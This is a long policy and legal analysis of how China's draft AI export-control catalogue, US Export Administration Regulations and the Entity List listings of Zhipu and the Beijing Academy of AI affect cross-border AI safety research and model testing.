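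A first release is harder, because the technology is not yet public when the developer decides to publish it. The ministry proposes an automatic licence for open-source releases, so the developer would still have to report the release but could in principle go ahead almost immediately. The same treatment would apply to a Chinese company's own computing centres abroad, joint research that uses overseas resources, and work on international standards. The ministry also promised more help for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, when they share technology, build skills or write rules together.

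These licences have been promised, but National Law Review notes that the ministries have yet to define who qualifies and how to apply. If officials approve releases within a day, little will change for people who study open Chinese models, but if they begin asking questions about particular models, developers will have a reason to publish less. ChinaTalk says developers have an incentive to release large models before the rules become final, since anything public by then will be exempt.

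### The entries that touch safety work

Several of the other AI entries describe tools that safety researchers build or test.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | Work it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code, adapts it and hides it from detection, above set thresholds and able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Prohibited | Measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks |
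| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | Restricted | Finding and fixing flaws before attackers do |
| Detection of AI-generated media with at least 98% accuracy and recall (the share of fakes it catches) | Restricted | Work against deepfakes and fraud |
| Similar detection systems with at least 95% accuracy and recall, for the security of China's cross-border network data | Prohibited | Cooperation with the Chinese bodies that monitor such data |
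| Agents that plan tasks, use tools or work together, above set thresholds | Restricted | Testing what agents do without supervision |
| High-performing agents made specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Prohibited | Testing the agents whose failures could do the most harm |

The distinction between the first two rows will cause problems for people who test models' cyber abilities. Testing whether a model can attack a power company requires getting it to try, and a good test may include software that prompts the model, runs its code and improves the attack after each failure. If a Chinese team builds such a system and it works well enough, the ban could cover it. The team then could not send it to a foreign partner, even under the proposed automatic licences. A system that only finds flaws would need a licence. Many real systems both find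 flaws and carry out attacks, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to classify a technology by its measured abilities, actual functions and intended use, whatever they call the product.

A test score, such as the finding that a model broke into 12 of 40 simulated networks (invented figures), does not seem to count as malicious-code technology. But the log of a successful attack may contain working code, and a cautious laboratory will probably treat it like the tool itself. The rules on vulnerabilities would apply to any real flaw recorded in the log.

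The ban on agents depends partly on what an agent was built to do. Testing a general office agent on a simulated power grid does not make it prohibited, but an agent built to run the real grid could be. The ban is therefore likely to keep foreigners from testing the systems where an accident would be most serious, although few governments would let foreigners test such systems anyway.

One biomedical entry that also matters for AI safety would prohibit exports of certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or giving them new abilities by growing them through successive generations. A Chinese virologist who wrote detailed model answers for a test of dangerous biological knowledge would have to keep these techniques out of anything she sent abroad. Sending only the questions and a pass rate would carry much less legal risk.

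### A foreign tester who wants an unreleased checkpoint

Suppose a Beijing company plans to publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in six weeks. A British institute asks for a checkpoint now so that it can test the model for dangerous abilities in London before the release.

Under the current duty, the company should register first, because it would be licensing technology in China for use abroad. The duty applies even though the institute pays nothing. The company doesn't need approval, but the ministry will learn that a foreign body is receiving an unreleased model. Some companies may decline for that reason alone, especially if the institute belongs to a foreign government.

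If the draft becomes final unchanged, the company will need a licence. The exemption for public technology does not apply because the weights are not public yet, and the automatic licence for open-source releases does not clearly cover a private copy for one tester. The institute might argue that the tests are joint research using overseas resources, namely its own computers. That argument would be stronger if both sides had designed the tests and planned to share the findings. An independent evaluator would have a weaker case because it does not want the developer to help design the tests. The ordinary procedure could take 45 working days even if the application were approved at every stage, and the model would be public by then.

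The proposed rules could make it easier for a company to publish a model worldwide than to show it to one foreign tester before release. The ministry may not have intended this, and could fix it by adding safety testing to the list of automatic licences. Its published answers do not mention safety testing.

The institute can do much of the work without receiving the model's weights. It can test the unreleased model through an API, which is enough for asking dangerous questions or watching the model use tools, but not for tests that retrain the model to remove its safeguards or examine its internal calculations. The company could run those tests in Beijing to the institute's instructions and send back the scores. If the company instead opened a special connection that exposed the model's internal workings, that would no longer resemble the ordinary API access that the ministry excluded from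 the controls. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that handing over controlled technical material alongside a service needs its own review.

Testers could also travel to Beijing and leave the weights there, but they would have to be careful about what the engineers explained to them. The engineers face more risk, because an illegal technology export can also lead to a ban on leaving China.

### Manus and the change-of-control trigger

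The third registration trigger is a change to a foreign owner or controller, as happened recently when Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. The companies signed the deal in December 2025. China's Commerce Ministry reviewed it, and a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, then ended in the deal's reversal.

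ChinaTalk interprets the new trigger as making that case a general rule. Beijing had to use its investment powers to undo the Manus sale. On this reading, it could require an export licence for a similar sale under a final catalogue, even if the company had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk is probably right about the purpose, but the wording covers technology "in China", so the owners of a company that had moved its engineers and code abroad years earlier could argue that the sale transferred nothing in China. For now, the trigger leads only to registration.

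A grant to a Chinese safety group does not change who controls its technology. A foreign investor who bought a Chinese testing company would have to check whether its tools were on the list, as would founders who put a Chinese company under a new foreign parent. According to National Law Review, a minority stake does not by itself trigger the controls if it changes neither the owner nor the "actual controller". But the announcement does not define "actual controller", and an investor with a small stake and strong veto rights might come close to being one.

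### Safety and trade leverage

The Commerce Ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI entries. It says criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that export restrictions will help keep AI under human control. It calls the revision routine and denies that it is aimed at any country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call such updates necessary to protect national security and keep core technologies from leaving the country.

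Others see the controls as a bargaining tool. 聯合新聞網's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, a Taiwanese news report, presents the draft as a reply to US chip controls. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary that approves of the rules, says China is building up counterparts to the American controls in fields where it leads. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue of recent years as a collection of technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare earth processing. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the draft was "more than routine maintenance".

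Safety concerns explain only some of the entries well. A government worried about misuse would control automated malware and the modification of pathogens, and it gains little trade leverage by banning exports of agents built for its own defence systems. But safety does not explain the controls on solar cells, or on the design of AI chips and large computing clusters. Nor does it explain the main rule on models well. The ministry automatically licenses the publication of weights, which makes them available to every criminal with enough computing power, but a private transfer to one known company would normally need a full review. The rule makes more sense as a way to protect valuable technology while preserving the popularity of open models abroad.

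The evidence for leverage is mostly circumstantial, since no reported bargain has yet included the draft. Beijing adjusts other export controls in its dealings with Washington. In November 2026 it extended a suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and other materials for the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Licensing AI models would give it another control to tighten or relax in the same way. The two purposes can coexist, and Xi Jinping has described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. A foreign tester therefore risks having her licence depend on trade talks as well as on the merits of her tests.

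## US export controls on research knowledge and technical assistance

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover knowledge as well as goods. An American who explains her employer's unpublished training method to engineers in Beijing has exported it, even if she never sends them a file. A separate part of the EAR restricts some work that US persons do for foreigners, even when they transfer no American goods or knowledge. Open safety research is mostly outside these rules, because the EAR exclude published material and research that its authors intend to publish. The rules usually cover private help for one Chinese laboratory, although such help often needs no licence.

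### What the EAR cover besides goods

Besides goods and software, the EAR cover technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. This information can take any form, including speech. The EAR do not cover other information, so they do not restrict an American from telling Chinese colleagues why governments should require model testing or when she expects dangerous models to appear.

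According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as in force in August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover all items inside the United States as well as American items abroad. Chinese software is therefore subject to the EAR while it is in the United States. For example, if a Beijing laboratory emails its own evaluation code to California for comments, sending the code back to Beijing is an export.

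Foreign software sent to China is subject to the EAR if controlled American software makes up more than 25 percent of its value. American software counts as controlled here only if it would itself need a licence for China. If a London institute builds a testing program around unpublished American code that needs no such licence, the program is normally not subject to the EAR, but the American code still is if the institute sends it on separately.

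Not every item subject to the EAR needs a licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, and lawyers call the rest "EAR99". An EAR99 item can go to most recipients in China without a licence, but not to an organisation on the Entity List or for certain forbidden uses. Most unpublished safety methods and evaluation code are probably EAR99. Some software for breaking into computers is on the control list, so people who test models' cyber abilities need to check whether their tools are on it. In January 2025 BIS added an entry for the weights of advanced closed models, but it never enforced the rule containing that entry. BIS removed the entry in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

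### Exports, reexports and deemed exports

Technology can move in three ways that matter to researchers. In each example below, the item is the same unpublished program for testing models.

- An **export** is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A researcher in Boston emails the program to Shanghai.
- A **reexport** is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. A colleague in London who received the program from Boston forwards it to Shanghai.
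- A **deemed export** happens inside the United States, for example when the Boston researcher takes a visiting student from Wuhan through the source code on her screen.

US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the deemed export rule. The EAR treat a deemed export to anyone else as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada counts as a Canadian recipient. A deemed export generally needs a licence only if sending the same technology to that country would need one. This is why an American laboratory can usually show EAR99 code to its Chinese doctoral students.

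Under the EAR, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code orally or in writing. The EAR therefore cover teaching, advice and demonstrations only to the extent that they reveal technology or source code. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also included the use abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States. BIS rewrote the definition in 2016, and the current version omits this. An American engineer can now use her general skills in Beijing without exporting anything, but this does not allow her to pass on her former employer's unpublished methods.

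Giving someone a password also counts as an export if the giver knows that it will release controlled technology. A transmission with strong end-to-end encryption can fall outside the EAR's definition of an export, but only if nobody intentionally stores the data in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This exception therefore does not cover a researcher who takes controlled technology to Beijing on an encrypted laptop.

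### Published work

Under section 734.7, technology or software is published, and so outside the EAR, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes material in a journal that anyone may subscribe to, in an open library, on a public website or at a conference that interested members of the public can generally attend. It also includes open weights on a public site, but not weights that a developer gives only to people who promise not to pass them on.

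The exclusion also applies before publication. An author may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, or the organisers of an open conference, provided she intends the material to become public if it is accepted. A professor in California can therefore exchange such drafts with a co-author in Beijing. Published encryption software can remain subject to the EAR, which occasionally matters for tools that protect model weights.

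Publication removes only the published material from US export controls. If researchers publish a paper describing a testing method but keep the code private, they may share the paper with Chinese readers, but whether they may share the code requires a separate analysis.

Two smaller exclusions also help safety researchers. Instruction in a course that an academic institution lists in its catalogue is outside the EAR, and the rule's text does not limit this to American institutions. EAR99 technology is outside the EAR when it is released to help write or apply a technical standard that is public or that the participants intend to publish. An American can therefore contribute unpublished EAR99 test procedures to a Chinese group drafting a safety standard for publication. It is prudent to keep a record of that purpose, because the exclusion would not cover the same document sent as a favour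 to one member of the group.

### Research that the authors intend to publish

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, and its results must be the kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions on it for commercial or national security reasons. Company research can qualify as well as university research. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

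Researchers usually lose the fundamental research exclusion through the terms of a contract. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's staff guidance, *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, warns against letting a sponsor approve publications or limit the team by citizenship. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* adds that a contractual duty to safeguard the data ends the exclusion.

| Term of the agreement, or decision by the researchers | Are the results outside the EAR? |
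|---|---|
| The sponsor may check drafts to protect a patent, with only a temporary delay | Yes |
| The sponsor may check drafts solely for confidential information that it supplied | Yes |
| The sponsor may refuse permission to publish | No, while it has that right |
| The team must exclude citizens of certain countries | No |
| The partners must keep the results confidential | No |
| The researchers decide to keep part of the results private | The private part is not |
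| Every restriction has ended and the researchers are free to publish | Yes, from then on |

The rule on partly private results is a particular problem for safety researchers. A team that discovers how to remove a model's safeguards may publish the finding but withhold the working method so that criminals cannot use it. Many evaluators also keep their test questions secret, because a model that has seen the questions in training will score too well. Material withheld for either reason becomes subject to the EAR if it counts as technology or software. A program that removes safeguards clearly counts, but a list of test questions may not count as technology, since nobody needs it to build or run anything.

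The exclusion also does not cover a project's inputs. If an American company lends a university an unreleased model or equipment for an open study, the university may publish its findings, but the model and equipment stay subject to the EAR, and the university cannot freely send them to a partner in Beijing.

The University of South Florida tells staff in *Resources for SRAs* that the exclusion does not cover research done outside the United States or with listed organisations. Section 734.8 has neither limit. The university was writing about the EAR together with the State Department's rules on military technology, which limit their own exclusion to accredited American institutions, so the stricter advice may come from those rules. A professor whose university takes this view will still need its approval before she starts work in Beijing.

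### Limits on what US persons may do

Everything so far depends on an item being subject to the EAR. Section 744.6 restricts people instead. According to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online text from August 2026, a US person anywhere in the world needs a licence to support:

- nuclear explosive devices or missiles in certain countries, China among them;
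- chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or plants that make certain ingredients for chemical weapons;
- a military-intelligence user or use in China and several other countries.

Under section 744.6 of the EAR, support includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit a restricted end use or end user. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and people cannot protect themselves by avoiding the facts. For example, an American living in Singapore would need a licence to tune a Chinese model for the intelligence bureau of China's armed forces, even if she used only Chinese software and transferred nothing subject to the EAR. BIS would presume that it should refuse the licence. Section 744.6 would not cover a Singaporean doing the same job.

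The military intelligence category covers only the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces and certain work for them. It does not cover ordinary army units, the police or the civilian Ministry of State Security. Other US rules, including the State Department's controls on defence services, may still restrict help for those bodies.

Another part of section 744.6 covers US persons who authorise or deliver certain supplies for factories making advanced chips in China, or who service equipment there, even if the items are not American. Few safety researchers do this, though someone developing chips with built-in monitoring might if her work took her into a Chinese factory. US persons are exempt from this part if they work for a company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese entity owns a majority of the company.

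How the research exclusions apply to these limits on people is less certain. Section 744.6 expressly excludes published information and fundamental research only in the part on chip-making. For weapons and military intelligence, the best authority is a 2024 proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security described it as "longstanding policy" that the limits do not cover activities relating to published material or fundamental research. That statement should reassure someone who gives an open lecture that an intelligence officer happens to attend, but relying on it for a paid contract with an intelligence unit would be rash, even if the contract allowed everything to be published.

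### The 2025 statement on training AI models

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (13 May 2025) describes three AI-related activities that may need a licence under these limits. Two involve supplying advanced chips. The third is a US person performing any contract, service or employment that they know may help train AI models for a party headquartered in China.

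An introductory sentence limits all three activities to cases where there is knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The last activity is therefore better read narrowly, although its description alone would cover almost any technical job at a Chinese AI company. The narrower reading also fits section 744.6, which a policy statement cannot amend.

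WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) points out that guidance like this statement, although not a regulation, can give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement. An American who learns that the laboratory she advises also trains models for a military-intelligence unit can no longer easily argue that she saw no connection between the two. BIS also warned that it might put foreign organisations on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had not broken the EAR.

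BIS defined training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimisation to improve its performance. This definition covers alignment training, because it adjusts the model to make it follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but it does not cover testing a finished model on a set of questions.

### The unfinished proposal of 2024

In July 2024 BIS proposed much wider limits. It issued two draft rules on the same day as a related State Department proposal, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce and State Departments Issue Proposed Rules* (2024). Congress had given BIS the power in December 2022 to control US persons' activities relating to foreign military, security and intelligence services.

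The draft on military and intelligence users would have extended the ban on unlicensed support for military intelligence to cover military users generally, military production and a broader class of intelligence users. It would also have expanded the rule on sending items to military users in China from a specified set of items to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 code. The second draft dealt with security services such as the police. If both had taken effect, an American would have had to look into a Chinese laboratory's government customers much more closely before agreeing to advise it.

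The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to have adopted either draft. Its last formal step on the military and intelligence draft appears to be a notice about the comment period, posted on 26 September 2024. In February 2026 a public tracker of federal rules still listed that draft as a proposal, and the text of section 744.6 in August 2026 showed no amendment since January 2025. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS used section number 744.24, which it had reserved for intelligence users, to restrict data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies.

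BIS still has the power that Congress granted, so it could return to the idea. The delay also has a downside for researchers, because the draft would have written the exclusion for published work and fundamental research into the definition of "support."

### Four kinds of help for a laboratory in Beijing

Suppose an American researcher at a university in California helps a private AI laboratory in Beijing that is not on the Entity List. She could give a public lecture, debug its evaluation code, advise on alignment training or take a job there.

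Material that a researcher presents at a lecture open to anyone interested counts as published and is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even if staff from a listed organisation attend. At an invitation-only seminar or over dinner afterwards, she can repeat anything already in print, but explaining an unpublished method is an export to the people who hear it. End use matters little for an open lecture, because she does not know what each listener will do with the material. It would matter if a military-intelligence body hired her to speak.

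The evaluation code belongs to the laboratory, which keeps it private. If she corrects a copy on her computer in California and sends it back, she is exporting software. The software is probably EAR99, so she needs no licence to send it to this laboratory, but she would need one for a listed laboratory. If the two sides had agreed to publish the code as part of a joint study, and neither could stop the other from doing so, the code would be outside the EAR even if the laboratory were listed. If they planned to publish only the scores, the code would still be subject to the EAR.

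The answer can depend on what the code does. If it runs cyberattacks to test whether a model can complete them, part of it may be on the control list and need a licence even if the recipient is unlisted. The laboratory might also use the scores from her corrected program as a reward signal to train the model. Her debugging would then assist training, but section 744.6 would apply only if she knew of a connection to weapons or military intelligence.

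Advice on alignment training is harder to assess because it mixes published and private knowledge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers the second model scores highly. Researchers have described these steps in many papers, so she can explain them to anyone. But her university's unpublished data recipe, or settings a company told her in confidence, are technology subject to the EAR.

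Advice that she works out on the spot, after looking at the laboratory's failed training run, falls in between. It looks like technology because it is unpublished and may help to develop a model. But if she forms it in Beijing from published methods and the laboratory's own data, it may not be of US origin. This rarely matters for an unlisted laboratory, since the advice would be EAR99 at most. For a listed one, it could decide whether she needs a licence, so she would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion first.

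The end use also matters more for this advice than for a lecture or a bug fix, because the 2025 statement directly concerns training. She has little reason to expect a military-intelligence use from a general chatbot company with no known defence work, but a contract with an intelligence unit or a request to train the model on reconnaissance images would give her strong reason to expect one. If the laboratory publishes its weights, anyone can use the model, including the Chinese armed forces, but that possibility is a much weaker basis for liability than a known customer. The words "may assist or benefit" could in theory cover it, but a reading this broad would catch almost any contribution to open software.

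Working at the laboratory is not unlawful in itself. Code she writes there from scratch is probably Chinese in origin, and the current definition of a release does not cover her general skills. Unpublished code she brings from California remains US-origin, and she may not give it to a listed employer without a licence. Publication protects her less than it did at the university because companies keep much of their research private.

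Section 744.6 expressly treats employment as a form of support, so a US person working on an AI team in China must consider the end use for as long as she has the job. She will also learn far more about the customers than a visiting lecturer would. If she later discovers that her team's model is going to a military-intelligence unit, she must stop the work that assists it or obtain a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. A British colleague would not have this duty, though he too would need a licence to forward American code that requires one.

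### Why safety methods get no special treatment

The EAR have no category for safety research, and a sender's good intentions do not exempt the research. A simple exception would be hard to write because methods such as learning from human feedback can teach a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent and also make it more useful for nearly everything else. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model it had trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A Chinese laboratory that received an improved, unpublished version of the method would probably gain a product that was both safer and more useful. If the laboratory's customer were a military-intelligence unit, the same training would help the model follow that unit's orders.

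An exception for safety would also be easy to abuse, since a developer could describe almost any improvement in reliability as a safety measure. The argument for an exception is that dangerous models threaten people everywhere, so Americans benefit when a Chinese laboratory's safeguards work. That argument is strongest for techniques that do little except prevent harm, such as filters that detect questions about making pathogens. The EAR treat these filters, if unpublished, like any other software.

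Researchers can avoid most of the difficulty by publishing a method, which takes it outside the EAR for every recipient. For some safety work, this creates the wrong incentive. A team that has found a serious weakness in many models may want to tell five or six developers privately so they can fix it before anyone else finds out. If one of those developers is in Beijing, the warning is an export that the team has to check. If that developer is on the Entity List, the team may need a licence to send the warning, though it could post the same details online without one.

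## The US Entity List and the listing of Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of AI

In early 2025 the US government put Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which had both taken a visible part in international AI safety work, on the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send either of them an item subject to the EAR now needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. This applies even to EAR99 code, which could go to most other Chinese laboratories without a licence. The list restricts only what people send, so foreigners may still meet a listed organisation, buy from it and write papers with it.

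### How the US government lists an organisation

BIS started the list in 1997 to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and has since widened it to cover many other threats to American security and foreign policy interests. To list an organisation, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against those interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The organisation need not have broken any law, and no court reviews the evidence beforehand.

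The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations are on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense and Energy departments have seats, as does the Treasury where appropriate. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

BIS then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It may do so without warning or public comment, so a listed organisation's partners may learn of the decision only once it already binds them. BAAI's listing took effect on 25 March 2025, three days before the notice was published. Goods already in transit could continue under the old rules for about a month, but this exception did not cover code that a researcher planned to email the following week.

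Each entry sets out a licence requirement and a review policy. The requirement may cover everything subject to the EAR or only items on the Commerce Control List. The review policy indicates how BIS will treat an application. An applicant has a real chance under case-by-case review, needs an unusually strong case under a presumption of denial, and has almost no chance under a policy of denial.

A listed organisation can ask the committee to remove it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that preparing the request takes about 15 hours, but getting all the departments to agree is much harder. A department that disagrees with the result can take it to more senior officials and ultimately the president. Under the committee's published procedures, the decision is then final, and the organisation cannot use the ordinary appeal procedure in the EAR.

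The United States sometimes removes entries from the list. In November 2025 BIS removed several entries under China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025). In January 2025, in the same notice that listed Zhipu, the committee removed two Indian atomic research centres and Indian Rare Earths, a state-owned minerals company, to ease energy cooperation with the United States, including joint research.

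### What people may still do with a listed organisation

The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in its guidance that Americans may deal with listed organisations, but it treats any such transaction as a "red flag" to look into before going ahead. Buying from a listed organisation is also lawful, but the buyer should check that any American goods involved reached the seller with the right authorisation.

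For a researcher in California who works with BAAI, the rules come out roughly as follows.

| Activity | Does she need a licence because of the listing? |
|---|---|
| Meeting BAAI staff, or lecturing to them from published work | No |
| Downloading and testing BAAI's open models | No |
| Paying BAAI for a set of Chinese test questions | No, if she sends back nothing subject to the EAR |
| Exchanging drafts of a joint paper that both sides intend to publish | No |
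| Sending private evaluation code along with the draft | Yes |
| Lending BAAI a server with American chips | Yes |

Payments also have to comply with separate US sanctions lists.

Universities often set stricter rules than the government. Northwestern University's *Restricted Party FAQs* (2025) tells staff to send nothing to a restricted organisation abroad and to consult the export control office before finishing a joint manuscript. It advises them to weigh the benefits and risks, including any overlap with federal funding, before even commenting on a paper led by someone at such an organisation. It also warns against deleting a foreign co-author's name, because funding agencies could see this as concealment.

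American universities seem to break these rules rarely, or at least rarely report doing so. In the ten years to August 2024, they sent BIS at least nine reports of possibly illegal exports to listed organisations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). Some of these exports involved genetic material. The true number of violations is probably higher, because a professor who emails a private program to an old colleague at a listed organisation may not realise there is anything to report.

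### Zhipu

BIS listed Zhipu and nine related companies on 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The only reason BIS gave for the ten listings was that the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" (Federal Register, 2025). It named no military customer, contract or model. Anyone supplying the companies with items subject to the EAR needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

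Eight months earlier, Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The accusation, even if true, does not mean Zhipu broke the commitments, which concern severe risks from a developer's models and do not forbid work for the armed forces. Signing them gave Zhipu no protection under US export law.

Zhipu said that it "strongly disagrees" with the decision, according to Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity list* (2025), which cited the South China Morning Post. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* reported that Zhipu also claimed to have all the core technology it needed, so the listing would not significantly affect its business. A company trying to reassure its customers would say this whether or not it was true.

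American testers can still study Zhipu's models by downloading its open weights, or by sending ordinary questions to its API and recording the answers. But if they find a way to remove a model's safeguards, they need a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished program that fixes the problem.

A search for Z.ai, the company's current name, may miss the entry because the notice predates that name. The notice lists "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as other names for the main company.

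### The Beijing Academy of AI

BAAI was an even more familiar partner for foreign safety researchers. In March 2024 it helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval. BIS added BAAI to the Entity List a year later.

The US accusation against BAAI is more specific than the one against Zhipu. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support military modernisation. BIS also said they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". It published no evidence for either claim.

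BAAI's entry also carries a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to some items made outside the United States with American technology. Zhipu's notice does not include this designation. A German institute that wants to lend BAAI a computer assembled in Europe would therefore have to check how its chips were made, even if no American company had handled the machine.

BAAI called the listing unjustified and urged Washington to reverse it. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reports for the state-run China Daily that BAAI cited in its defense its publicly accessible research and its part in international dialogues on AI safety. Both points are true, but neither rebuts the accusation, because an institute could publish most of its research, hold safety meetings and still design a chip for the army.

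### Effects on collaboration

After Zhipu's listing, the news service MLex predicted harm to business confidence and international cooperation in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025). There is little evidence of what has happened since, and it is mixed.

Some contact with BAAI continued in forms that did not require anyone to send it private technology. Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, both scientists at Canadian universities, spoke at its annual conference in June 2025, about ten weeks after the listing. BAAI also remained part of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which hosted a plenary on AI safety in Shanghai that July.

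An AI conference excluded certain Chinese scholars, which led to a boycott in March 2026. The organisers may not have had the Entity List in mind, but the case suggests that worry about a list can lead an institution to exclude people even from an activity as open as submitting a paper.

There seems to be no public record of a cancelled safety project with either Zhipu or BAAI. This is weak evidence that the listings did no harm, because an American university that drops a plan has no reason to announce it, and the most likely losses are private exchanges that never began.

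### Other listed universities and companies

Several other listed organisations do AI research that could interest a safety researcher.

- The University of Science and Technology of China joined the list in May 2024 with several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as George Mason University's *Additional Restrictions Placed on Universities in China* tells its staff.
- Beijing Institute of Technology, Sichuan University and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China were on the list by January 2024, according to Caltech's *Foreign Universities Sanctioned by the U.S. Government* (2024).
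- Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, both strong in engineering, are also listed.
- Among companies, the list includes Huawei, which makes AI chips and models, and the model developers iFlytek and SenseTime. It also includes the server makers Inspur and Sugon.

Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory do not appear to be on the Entity List. BIS can add either of them overnight, so a sender should check the current list on the day she sends anything.

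Tsinghua's absence from the list also shows that being unlisted proves little. According to MERICS, the university does military AI research alongside its civilian work, which is broadly what BIS accuses Zhipu and BAAI of doing. Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, and some people have worked for both. A Californian researcher needs a licence to email private code to a professor's Tsinghua address if she knows that he will use it at Zhipu.

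### The Affiliates Rule

BIS named ten Zhipu companies because, under its usual approach, listing a parent restricts its branches, which are part of the parent, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. This approach left gaps. For example, BIS listed the Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was meant to close such gaps. It extends the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed organisations directly or indirectly own at least 50 percent. Their stakes are added together, so an entity owned 30 percent by one listed organisation and 20 percent by another is covered (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*).

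The rule's text in the Federal Register (2025) gives a longer example. Company A, whose entry requires a licence for everything, owns 35 percent of Company C. Company B, whose entry is less strict, owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so Company C is covered, and A's stricter terms apply to it. The same would be true if the two shares were reversed. Company C owns half of Company D, so D is also covered, although A and B together indirectly own only 25 percent of it (half of 50).

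Applied to Chinese AI organisations, the rule would have these effects. The shareholdings are invented.

| Possible partner | While BIS suspends the rule | If the rule returns unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory inside BAAI | Restricted | Restricted |
| A separate testing company, 60% owned by BAAI | Unrestricted unless BIS lists it by name | Restricted |
| A spin-off in which the University of Science and Technology of China holds 30% and iFlytek 20% | Unrestricted unless BIS lists it by name | Restricted |
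| A company in which Zhipu holds 40% and chooses most of the board | Unrestricted unless BIS lists it by name | Not automatically restricted, but a red flag |
| A joint laboratory inside Tsinghua that Zhipu funds | Depends on whether Zhipu will receive or use the item | The same |

Even where a partner is unrestricted, the sender needs a licence if she knows that the item will go on to a listed organisation.

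The 50 percent rule is hard to apply to joint laboratories and non-profits, because many have no shares to count. If BAAI founded a charity to test models, for example, nobody would own it in the ordinary sense, so the rule would not clearly apply. Shared board members would still be a warning sign, and BIS could list the charity by name.

The rule makes the sender responsible for finding out who owns her partner. If she knows that a listed organisation holds a stake but cannot establish its size, she must resolve the question, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence. Liability is strict, so an honest mistake is no defence. Checking ownership could be the most troublesome part for a small research group, because private Chinese companies do not always disclose their owners and a free search of the government's lists would no longer be enough. A covered affiliate may ask for an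 exclusion, but changing its owner's entry to allow this takes a unanimous vote.

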